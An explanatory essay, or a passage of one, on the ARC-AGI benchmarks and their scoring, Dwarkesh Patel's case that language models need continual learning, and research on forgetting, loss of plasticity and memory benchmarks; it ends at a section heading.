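| | Red starts in | Blue is in | Red ends in |
|---|---|---|---|
| First example | Cell 2 | Cell 7 | Cell 6 |
| Second example | Cell 9 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
| Test | Cell 1 | Cell 9 | ? |

"Move red four cells to the right" explains the first example but not the second, where red moves five cells to the left. "Move red until it touches blue" explains both, so the answer is cell 8.

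The puzzles require no language or schooling. They rely on basic ideas about objects, goals, small numbers and geometry, which some developmental psychologists think people are born with. Every puzzle has its own rule, and Chollet kept some puzzles private so that developers could not train on them.

### Five years of low scores, then o3

Language models did badly on ARC-AGI-1 for years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, although a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations had won a 2020 contest with a score of about 20%. Chollet compared a language model to a store of small programs. He thought it could retrieve the program that suited a prompt, but could not combine several into a new one for an unfamiliar task.

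In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored far higher. Chollet reported its results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). (He and Mike Knoop founded ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the tests.)

| | Score on private puzzles | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| o3, 6 samples per puzzle | 75.7% | $26 |
| o3, 1,024 samples per puzzle | 87.5% | $4,560 |

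ARC Prize estimated these costs from the later price of o3-pro. It had paid people roughly $5 per puzzle. OpenAI had trained o3 on three-quarters of the public training puzzles, which the 2019 rules allowed. Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks, but said o3 was not AGI because it still failed some very easy puzzles.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but required more steps of reasoning. People take about 300 seconds on average to solve one of its puzzles, compared with 30 for the first version. Chollet had expected o3 to score below 30%, and early scores were about 3%. The blogger Alberto says in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that by July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had passed 90% on both versions at a negligible cost per puzzle.

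ARC Prize suspects that developers' training, deliberately or not, made these puzzles familiar to their models. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the third version, explains how a developer could do this. A model writes puzzles in the same style and solves them, a program checks the answers, and the developer trains the model on the successful reasoning. After millions of such puzzles, most new ones would require little adaptation.

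The paper's evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, while solving a puzzle, wrote that 3 stood for green and 6 for magenta. This is ARC's colour code, but the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the code. Gemini had evidently seen ARC material in training, though this does not show how much the material helped. Training on artificial puzzles can work, at least in combination with other methods, as the winner of ARC Prize's 2025 contest shows. This small model, which trained on such puzzles and also adjusted its weights during the test, scored 24%.

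### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 simple games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, but nobody explains what the controls do or how to win. The player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. ARC Prize published only 25 games and made the other 110 different, so that practice on the public games would help less.

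Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only the games that at least two of them completed. Its statement that people can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two testers solved each one, not that a typical person can solve them all. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimated from the play records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

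The score depends on how many actions an agent uses. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. *VISTA* (2026), whose experiments used the official scoring program, gives the formula:

level score = min(1.15, (human actions / agent actions)²)

In ARC Prize's example, a person completes a level in 10 actions and an AI system needs 100. The ratio of human to AI actions is 0.1, so the system scores 0.1², or 1%. Squaring the ratio penalises systems that try actions at random until something works. The cap of 1.15 prevents one lucky shortcut from dominating the average.

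Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first counts once and the fifth counts five times. Suppose an agent plays such a game as follows:

| Level | Weight | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 40 | 25% |
| 4 | 4 | 30 | 60 | 25% |
| 5 | 5 | 40 | Not completed | 0% |

The weighted scores (1 + 2 + 0.75 + 1 + 0) add up to 4.75. Dividing by the total weight of 15 gives 32%, although the agent completed four of the five levels. A second rule limits the game score to the weighted share of levels completed, here 10/15, so that extra credit on early levels cannot make up for failing to complete later ones.

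Only actions within the game count, so an agent can reason for any length of time between moves. This follows Chollet's definition, which measures how much experience a system needs, not how much computing it does. He suggested in 2019 that researchers might also want to measure computing, energy or time.

### From 0.5% to 62.7% in six months

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose much faster than on the earlier versions. The table shows successive results on private games with ARC Prize's standard harness.

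| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The first figure was originally 0.25%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The baseline was then the second-best of ten players, which is harder to match than the median.

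GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, which carries over the model's private reasoning from one move to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that with this harness and the highest reasoning setting, the model needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had predicted that people would still need fewer actions than AI systems even after the systems learned to complete the games, and it acknowledges that this was wrong.

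People were still much cheaper than Astra. The run that scored 62.7% cost $26,098 for 55 games, or about $475 per game. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $342 per game. Human testers received about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* treats cost as a key part of efficiency, and by that standard Astra was much less efficient than people. The human fee mostly pays for a person's time, however. ARC Prize estimates that the electricity equivalent of a tester's brain activity would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game.

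Astra kept compact notes on the rules, the positions of objects and its plans. One entry recorded the turn, the player's coordinates, and that the player was facing west and carrying nothing. ARC Prize describes such notes as symbolic world models. The notes weaken LeCun's claim that language models cannot predict the results of their actions, though the games follow fixed rules and lack the messy detail of real video.

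### The harness dispute

The standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface. A model can keep notes in its replies, but the harness discards the model's private reasoning after each move. The version that OpenAI criticised in July also dropped the oldest messages when the record became too long.

OpenAI argued that GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out each game again on every turn. The company turned on two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning, and the other summarises old material when the record gets too long. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

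Chollet largely accepted the complaint. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out harnesses designed for the benchmark but considered general settings fair if every customer could use them. He acknowledged that different settings could make companies' scores harder to compare. ARC Prize now publishes two sets of results, one from the standard harness and one from the Provider Adapter, which uses the company's own memory features.

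| Astra's reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better in the adapter with reasoning off than in the standard harness with maximum reasoning. TNW also corrects a widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, since the two scores came from different harnesses. The fair comparison is between their scores in the standard harness, 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol.

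TNW's headline overstates the harness's contribution. The adapter contains no hints about the games, so it preserves only what the model saw or worked out. The same kind of memory raised Sol only to 38.3%, on easier games. Most of Astra's improvement over Sol must therefore have come from the model itself, though it needed the memory to use its full ability.

The adapter is also closer to how people were tested, because people remember what they were thinking a move ago. But deciding what to write down is a useful skill, and Astra played much worse when it had to rely on its notes than when its earlier reasoning was kept. ARC Prize still expects a future AGI to solve the games with the standard harness.

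A harness designed for particular games, by contrast, can contain its designers' knowledge. Researchers at Duke University built one for three public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but on a further game the model scored 0% with or without it. TNW reports that an Nvidia harness enabled Claude Opus 5 to clear every level. The more knowledge of the games the engineers built into that harness, the less the result shows about the model.

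Astra can also write such tools for itself. In a third harness, which let it run code, it wrote a program to navigate a maze, then added others to handle combat and predict guards' movements. The human testers had neither code nor a scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

### What the scores refute

Chollet's oldest claim about language models, that more pretraining would not let them solve unfamiliar puzzles, has held up. ARC Prize's paper reports that models without reasoning still performed poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. This supports the modest claim that pretraining alone is not enough.

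Chollet sees o3 as a departure from the scaling he criticised. In his account, it searches through possible chains of reasoning and writes a new program, in ordinary language, for each puzzle. He admitted that this description was speculative. He had long favoured program search guided by deep learning, so he could present o3 as support for his view. He also saw weaknesses in o3, which could not test its programs by running them and had learned to reason from examples that people had labelled.

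However o3 works internally, OpenAI built it by adding reinforcement learning to a pretrained language model, which is the method in use today. Chollet can say that reasoning models solved a problem that larger pretrained models could not, but he cannot then use the older models' failures as evidence against the current method as a whole.

In March 2026, ARC Prize still made the stronger claim that models reason well only in fields they already know and where a program can check their answers during training. It also wrote that machines able to adapt efficiently enough to produce paradigm-shifting innovation were "still well outside our reach". Six months later, Astra learned unfamiliar games in fewer actions than the median player. This is strong evidence that models can reason well about things they do not already know, at least in small worlds with fixed rules, but the games did not test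 paradigm-shifting innovation. OpenAI's announcement of Astra quotes Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, as saying that the model had become more efficient at learning as well as better at playing.

The evidence would be weaker if OpenAI had trained Astra on large numbers of similar games. ARC Prize's report on Astra does not discuss such training, although the foundation suspected that models had been trained in a similar way for the earlier tests. The private games were designed to limit the benefit, but a developer could still generate many kinds of game with hidden rules. In Chollet's terms, Astra would then have started with larger priors than the human players, and its low number of actions would be a poorer measure of its intelligence.

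It is also unclear how well the scores predict performance on other tasks. Chollet wrote in 2019 that a good intelligence test should show how its scores relate to success at real tasks. TNW reported that when Astra came out, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it the same score on its broad intelligence index as the model it replaced. Astra also failed to meet Epoch AI's standard for an employee. Either ARC-AGI-3 measures a narrow kind of learning, or ordinary work depends heavily on other abilities.

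### Whether each new test moves the goal

Chollet and his colleagues have introduced a harder test each time AI systems did well on the last one. This leaves them open to the charge that critics change the standard whenever a machine meets it. Chollet answered a general version of this charge in 2019. He argued that when a program won at chess without learning as a person does, it showed that people had been wrong to treat chess skill as proof of machine intelligence. He would accept only tasks that test whether a machine can learn a broad range of new skills.

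ARC was meant to be such a test, so this answer does not fully explain why passing it is not enough. Chollet gave a more useful criterion in his December 2024 report on o3, where he wrote that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. By that criterion, a new test can check whether such tasks still exist, but passing any one test cannot prove that none remain.

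Under this criterion, the time AI systems take to reach a high score on each new test is informative. They took five years on ARC-AGI-1, at most 16 months on ARC-AGI-2, and less than six months on ARC-AGI-3 if the Provider Adapter counts. If they need only a few weeks for the next test of this kind, Chollet will find it hard to argue that an important gap remains.

But ARC Prize may not make another test of this kind. It is considering how to measure recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves, and open-ended innovation. Most people cannot improve an AI system, so failing such a test would not show that a model falls short of ordinary human intelligence. The charge of moving the goal would then be stronger, unless untrained people could do the tasks.

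Chollet's expectations have changed along with the results. After o3, he wrote that everyone's intuitions about AI needed updating, and he correctly forecast that its cost would fall quickly. The 2026 paper, which lists him as the benchmark's designer, predicts that AI agents will transform software engineering and eventually most of the economy, one field at a time, as companies pay for the necessary data and automatic checks.

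ARC Prize now calls Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization" but does not claim that it is AGI. It notes that the games have fixed rules and definite endings, while the real world is more complex and open-ended. Knoop says there is not yet enough evidence to call Astra AGI.

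## Patel's case that models must learn on the job

Dwarkesh Patel is more interested in what people learn at work over many months than in skills like playing an ARC game, which a player can learn without remembering anything from last month. He thinks language models have no good way to learn what people learn on the job. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem".

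Patel's evidence came from his own podcast. He had spent more than 100 hours building language-model tools to tidy transcripts, pick clips to post and help him write essays. He rated the models five out of ten at these tasks, which impressed him. But they did not improve with practice, and adjusting the prompt produced far less improvement than he saw in employees. His human editors got better by noticing small things about the audience and his tastes, without anyone designing a course for them. He still paid a person to rewrite transcripts, although Claude 4 Opus could technically do it.

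Patel concluded that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and make small improvements as they practise. A model can do some of this within a session. After he rewrote its bad paragraphs and told it what was wrong, its next suggestions were good, but it retained none of this in the following session. He estimated that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared.

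### The saxophone students

A child learns the saxophone by blowing into it, listening and adjusting. Patel imagines a teacher who instead gives a student one attempt, sends her away at her first mistake and writes down what went wrong. The next student, who has also never played, reads the instructions and tries to play Charlie Parker. When he fails, the teacher improves the instructions for the student after him.

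Each new student stands for a new session, and the instructions stand for the prompt or saved notes. No student gets to practise, which for a model would mean changing its weights. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (Dwarkesh Podcast, August 2026), Patel imagines an infinite queue of students who write the notes themselves. He still thinks no text could enable the next student to play well on the first try.

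The analogy is persuasive partly because playing an instrument is a physical skill that is hard to put into words. Office work depends more on language, and a model starting a session is more like a trained musician reading notes about a band she has just joined than like a beginner. Patel's case is strongest for the parts of a job that even an experienced person cannot learn by reading.

### Preparing skills one at a time

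In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel points out that developers pay for practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argues that this preparation is pointless if models will soon learn such skills on the job, and that general intelligence is not near if they won't.

Patel recalls a dinner at which a biologist said that her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that a network could easily be trained to do that. Patel thought the reply missed the point, because it would not be worth building a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, then another for its next small task. A human worker can learn each task from a brief explanation and makes a hundred such judgements a day, many of them different from the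 previous day's.

Patel accepts that, for common tools such as browsers, teaching a skill once during training is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it separately. But he thinks people underestimate how much of a job is specific to one company.

The dilemma is weaker than it looks, because a company that expected human-like learners in four years could still profit from teaching models Excel now. A company that was unsure would sensibly teach such skills and work on human-like learning too. Its spending therefore shows more about what it hopes to sell soon than about when it expects general intelligence. Zvi gives a simpler explanation in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, which is that reinforcement learning clearly works and learning on the fly does not yet.

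The preparation might also teach models how to learn. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026), Patel describes this as the companies' main bet. They hope that a model trained on millions of checkable tasks will be able to pick up unfamiliar ones within a session.

Patel's main objection is that many skills are not what he calls grindable. Developers can give a thousand agents identical copies of a programming project and compare the results, but Amazon would block a thousand agents sent through the same checkout, although replicas of websites may solve that problem. Nobody can rerun an election or the founding of a company a thousand times, and the outcome may take years. Patel argues that a system has to learn such work from a small amount of real experience.

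### The comparison with amnesia

Andrej Karpathy has compared language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who cannot form new memories. The investors Aubakirova and Bornstein (2026) make the same comparison in *Why We Need Continual Learning*, citing the film *Memento*, whose hero tattoos notes on his body because he will forget everything else.

Many researchers, including Sutskever, see the same gap. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, compares today's training to the expert systems of earlier decades, for which programmers wrote down specialists' knowledge as rules. Companies now pay specialists for worked examples instead, and Millidge takes it as a sign that models lack the core of learning that they need so many.

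Patel claims less than Sutton, because he accepts that developers might add the missing ability to language models. In June 2025 he saw no obvious way to do so, but thought seven years might well be enough. He expects progress to be as gradual as it has been with in-context learning since GPT-3. Karpathy has guessed that the field is "three or four or five" important papers away, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*.

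Patel's critique is modest, which makes it easier to accept but also more likely to go out of date. Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, called models' inability to learn on the job the sort of limitation that holds until someone discovers a trick, as happened when developers applied reinforcement learning to chains of reasoning.

### Long contexts and written notes

One reply, which the Dwarkesh Podcast presents fairly, is that a model could keep its entire work history in its context, the text it can take into account at once. Patel estimates that models learn a million times less efficiently than people during training, but developers train a model once and spread that effort over billions of sessions. If a new employee needs six months to become productive, perhaps six months of experience could fit into the context.

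By Patel's own figures, the words an employee hears and reads in six months might nearly fit in a model's context window. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Six months of 40-hour weeks would then come to 2.1 million words, or about 2.8 million tokens. By early 2026, several companies offered context windows of one to two million tokens. The estimate leaves out everything the employee sees other than words, and it leaves out the model's own reasoning, which can be very long.

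So how much text a model can hold may be a smaller problem than how well it uses that text. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Patel that performance can fall when a model works with longer contexts than it trained on. Patel takes this as a sign that skills learned on short tasks may not carry over to long ones. He adds that the stored data would keep growing with every task and user. People instead compress what they learn, which he thinks helps them generalize.

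Notes take much less space, but Patel objects that they leave out things that matter later. Claude Code, for instance, often undid an improvement that he and the model had worked hard to find, because its summary of the session did not include the reason for the change.

In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Zvi blames most of the problems Patel describes on poor use of the tools. He says Patel could save his rewritten paragraphs as examples for later sessions, and a programmer could record the reason for an improvement beside the code. Zvi also disputes the saxophone analogy, arguing that the teacher can send in the same student in the same mental state as often as she likes. He thinks that with enough work he could write a program that made a robot play almost perfectly.

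Patel's own business now offers some support for this reply. According to an advertisement in the September 2026 podcast episode *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), his team uses Grok Bot to suggest edits from a file of his preferences and to choose possible clips. Patel had rated models five out of ten at several tasks, including picking clips. An advertisement is weak evidence of quality, and Patel still reviews the suggestions, but the written file evidently carries some of his taste from one session to the next.

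Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agrees that learning on the job is very useful, but thinks that something else usually holds models back. When he replied to Patel in 2025, models could not match programmers who had only three hours for a task, so months of experience on the job could not explain the difference. The same applies to many of the freelance projects that models still fail, since the freelancer may also be new to the client. Continual learning might help an AI become a better architect over the years, but not having worked with a client before does not explain why it produces a malformed 3D model.

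Greenblatt also thinks people learn at work by something like reinforcement learning. They notice whether a task went well and adjust. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but he sees these as shrinking differences of degree.

### What many copies could learn together

Even if one copy of a model learns slowly, a company can run many copies and combine their experience. Suppose a person needs six months to learn a job and a model needs a hundred times as much experience. One copy would need 50 years, but a hundred copies running in parallel would collect that experience in six months. If the model needed a million times as much experience as a person, as Patel estimates for training, the company would need a million copies to collect it in the same time.

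Patel expects that once models can learn on the job, pooling what their copies learn will have enormous effects, as he argued to Sutskever. By December 2025 he expected a slower start, because other companies would copy an early version and the thousandth copy of an AI consultant would learn less that was new than the first.

Pooling works best as a reply to Patel when many workplaces share the knowledge in question. A million copies of a model in other laboratories will not discover how one laboratory prepares its slides. Customers may also refuse to share their data, though Dwarkesh Podcast suggests that developers may offer discounts to those who agree or withhold the best models from those who don't.

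A company could start pooling what its models learn on the job before it had a model that learns as people do. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo helped write, describes developers training a model further every week, and later every day, with more and more data from its work. Such a system might adapt too slowly to a correction made that morning, but it would not begin each month with only what it knew the month before.

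### The Amodei and Douglas predictions

In August 2025, Amodei said there was "some evidence" that continual learning was another problem "not as difficult as it seems". In February 2026, according to Zvi, he told Patel that in-context learning falls somewhere between people's short-term and long-term learning. He thought the question of why models don't learn as people do was interesting but probably didn't matter.

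His colleague Sholto Douglas made a more testable prediction, that continual learning would be "solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. With the year almost over, this looks wrong. In August, Patel was still writing about what would change once it worked. In September, Millidge gave failure to solve it as one reason AI might not transform the world by 2036.

Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, also from the second half of 2026, describes continual learning as consisting entirely of harnesses that insert saved text into the context. It criticizes Claude's memory for bringing up irrelevant facts, such as the user's job search in response to a question about fruit flies. Mint's *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?* likewise describes the weights of released models as frozen. The prediction could still be correct, because a company may have a better method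 that it has not released, and Douglas did not define "satisfying".

### Whether AI researchers could find the method

Some forecasters think models do not need to learn like people yet, because they will soon be able to do AI research and find the missing method themselves. Kokotajlo told Patel in 2025 that this was almost their only serious disagreement. He gave continual learning a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, four years earlier than Patel's estimate. In November 2026, he told Patel that full automation of AI research was slightly more likely than not in 2027, and that limitations such as inefficient learning would then "melt away relatively quickly".

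Patel had called this idea "super implausible" in December 2025. He compared it to the joke about a business that loses money on every sale but will make it up in volume. He argued that people have looked for the algorithm behind general intelligence for most of a century, so a million copies of a researcher who cannot learn as well as a child are unlikely to find it.

However, a researcher can discover how to build an ability without having it. A program can measure how many examples a new method needs, so small experiments on learning can be checked automatically and repeated many times. Large training runs are slow and expensive to repeat, and researchers need judgement to decide which small results justify one.

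Developers' own measurements show rapid progress. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system able to do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct the work, and Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, but it used its own models to make the ratings.

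*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports a less favourable result from an independent test. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A second run of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol ended similarly. Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

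The result fits a distinction that Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains open language models, makes in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (Lambert, 2026). He expects models to become superhuman at the engineering behind large training runs within a few years. He thinks this will make experiments much easier but will not make the models "dramatically different in nature". John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, told Patel that a model can write far more code than a person without making a researcher a hundred times more productive, because the tasks the model does badly then limit the pace of the work.

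METR published its own assessment of the acceleration at Anthropic in November. A chapter title in Patel's interview with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, which Zvi reproduces in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, describes the finding as a doubling of AI progress. A doubling would help researchers find a missing method sooner, but it is much less than the runaway acceleration that Kokotajlo expects. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, sees a 10% to 20% chance of such a runaway within three years.

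### Patel's forecasts

Most of Patel's dated forecasts are not yet due.

| Forecast | Made in | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Even chance by 2028 that AI can handle a small business's taxes from start to finish | June 2025 | Open. In June 2026 he still found progress on computer use slow |
| Even chance by 2032 that AI learns any white-collar job as easily as a person | June 2025 | Open |
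| In 2026, companies will probably release something they call continual learning | December 2025 | Doubtful, since products still relied on saved text |
| Human-level continual learning may take another 5 to 10 years | December 2025 | Open |
| By 2030, significant progress on continual learning, but some knowledge work not automated | December 2025 | Open, but he now expects faster progress |

Douglas and his colleague Trenton Bricken had expected that by the end of 2026, AI agents would use computers reliably enough to do someone's taxes. Patel's doubts about that date look justified so far.

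Patel has since shortened his timeline considerably. In December 2025 he expected general intelligence "in the next decade or two". In an October 2026 interview, quoted in Hot Air's *How Soon Will AI Dramatically Change the Economy?* (2026), he thought systems that match people in every cognitive field were "a couple years away". The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap* reports that by November he was predicting AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

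Automated AI research probably explains part of the change. Patel told his October interviewer about an Anthropic employee who expected AI to beat people at AI research within nine months but would not say why. In November, Patel told Kokotajlo and Erdil that he had argued that extreme superintelligence could come soon.

Patel still seems to hold his diagnosis, because he repeated in August that AI cannot do whole jobs as well as people if it has to rely on notes. Together, the two claims suggest that he now expects models to learn on the job by about 2030. He could also mean, more narrowly, that models will be experts in the sense that the best tax lawyer in the country is an expert on her first morning at a new firm, before she has learned how that firm works.

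## How researchers try to make language models keep learning

A developer could easily program a released model to adjust its weights after every conversation, but Khurram Javed, who works with Sutton, told Sequoia Capital that an update based on a single example damages what the model already knew. Researchers have to overcome two obstacles before models can learn on the job as Patel wants. One is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities when it trains on new material. The other is loss of plasticity, in which a network that has trained for a long time becomes worse at learning anything new.

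### How new training damages old knowledge

A network uses the same weights for many purposes, so a change that helps with one task can harm another. Suppose a tiny network multiplies each of its two inputs by a separate weight and adds the results, and both weights are 0.5. For inputs of 1 and 1 it outputs 1, which is correct. It then has to learn to output 0 for inputs of 1 and 0. The second weight is multiplied by 0 in this example, so training changes only the first, lowering it from 0.5 to 0. The network now gets the new example right, but its output for the old one has fallen from 1 to 0.5.

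Training on both examples together would have found weights of 0 and 1, which fit both. Developers of language models do something similar, which Transformer describes as blending new information with old. This works, but they have to keep the old material and train on it again at each update, which would be impractical after every conversation. Researchers first observed forgetting in small networks more than 35 years ago, and some evidence suggests that larger language models may forget more.

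Brains seem to avoid the problem by dividing the work. The hippocampus stores new memories quickly in groups of neurons that overlap little, while the neocortex changes slowly. Some newer methods divide a model in a similar way.

### Networks that lose the ability to learn

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, including Sutton, tested the second obstacle, losing the ability to learn, separately from the first, forgetting. They gave image-recognition networks a long series of tasks. For each task, a network trained on 1,200 images to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses, before moving on to another pair. The researchers tested it only on the current pair, so forgetting earlier pairs could not lower its score. Later tasks were no harder than earlier ones.

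The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, their accuracy had fallen close to or below that of a linear network, a simpler design that cannot learn complicated patterns.

In another experiment, a network learned to recognise five kinds of picture, then ten, and so on up to 100, while continuing to train on the old ones. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same pictures, but after 40 kinds it started to fall behind. By the end its accuracy was 5% lower.

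A simulated ant that learned to walk by reinforcement learning failed more severely. It improved for about 3 million steps and then got worse, although its surroundings had not changed. After 20 million steps, it failed every time.

Dohare and colleagues found that many units (the network's artificial neurons) had stopped responding to almost all inputs, and others had become too similar to one another. A network starts with random weights, which make its units varied, but training gradually reduces that variety. Some popular techniques, including Adam, a standard method for adjusting weights, worsened the loss of the ability to learn. Penalising large weights often helped.

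The team's own remedy, continual backpropagation, replaces a few of the least useful units with new random ones as training goes on. The program keeps a running estimate of each unit's usefulness, u:

u ← 0.99u + 0.01 × |h| × (sum of |w|)

Here h is the unit's output and each w is a weight connecting it to the next layer. A unit that outputs 0.8 through weights whose sizes add up to 2 contributes 1.6. A unit that outputs 0.1 through weights whose sizes add up to 0.5 contributes 0.05, so the program would replace it first. In the experiment with 100 kinds of picture, the program replaced one unit in a layer of 512 about every 200 updates.

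A new unit's outgoing weights start at zero, so at first the unit does not affect the network's answers. The program then does not replace it for a set number of updates, so that it has time to become useful. With this method, the network learning 100 kinds of picture showed no loss of plasticity, and the ant kept improving.

Continual backpropagation keeps a network able to learn, but it does not by itself stop the network from forgetting. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that forgetting is "totally curable" if developers combine the method with a separate, learned step size for each weight. He has not yet demonstrated this in a language model. Dohare and colleagues did not test any language models, because a systematic study would take thousands of times as much computing as training one network.

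Their results leave it unclear how urgent the problem is for language models. In tests on scrambled images of handwritten digits, larger networks lost less plasticity, though even the largest lost some. The researchers also note that a network trained on only a few tasks may not lose plasticity. A company that wants to update its model a few times is therefore likely to encounter forgetting before loss of plasticity.

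### Memory outside the weights

The surest way to protect old knowledge is to leave the weights alone and have the harness save new knowledge as text.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this helps. In one of its six tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The column names are obscure, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. The agent gets a higher score for using fewer queries, so it benefits from remembering how the database works. Halfway through, the researchers rename the tables and change some formats, so some of what the agent remembers is now wrong.

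The researchers ran each system with and without memory of earlier questions, and calculated its gain:

gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

If an agent scores 0.40 without memory and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, its gain is 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, or 25%. The formula measures what the agent learned during the task, so a strong model gets no credit for what it already knew. The table shows some of the average results.

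| Form of memory | Model | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Notepad that the model edits | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| Mem0, which retrieves the ten most relevant memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Full history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| ACE, which keeps a playbook of lessons | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
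| Notepad that the model edits | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. But Mem0, one such system, matched the full history when both used GPT-5.4. The tasks were also short enough to favour a full history, which would be harder to keep over months of work.

The agents often stuck to early mistakes even after feedback showed they were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was best at carrying knowledge over to changed conditions when it used the notepad, but it took in new information better with the full history.

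*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests newer models on work that more closely resembles a job. Each of its 120 tasks has five levels, which are successive assignments in the same role. In one task, an agent compares two versions of a processor design, diagnoses a bug, adapts the fix, checks its security and writes a notice for customers. The agent must pass each level to reach the next. The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7% of levels when allowed to revise a failed submission once, and completed all five levels in 28 of the 120 tasks.

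It is hard to tell how much of this failure comes from poor learning. Opus 5 passed the first level in 86% of tasks and the fifth in only 23%, but one failure ends a task, so the rate has to fall from level to level. When it passed a level, it passed the next one 66% to 85% of the time, with no steady decline. The researchers did not run the agents with their memories erased between tasks, a comparison they acknowledge is needed to isolate what retained knowledge adds.

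The grading is also uncertain. An AI judge checks each submission against about 27 criteria per level, and the submission must meet all of them to pass. The judge agreed with people on 96.9% of individual criteria. If its errors were independent, it would judge every criterion correctly on about 42% of levels, though many of the errors would not change whether a submission passed.

Having the right knowledge is not always enough, either. *Learning on the Job* (2026) uses a banking test in which the agent has to find out the bank's policies for itself. The best published results are around 25%. Even when the test's creators put the essential documents directly into the prompt, the best models reached only about 40%. Better memory could therefore fix some failures, but most have another cause. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) extends this kind of testing to machine learning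 research, measuring whether earlier projects change how an agent approaches the next one.

### Small sets of new weights

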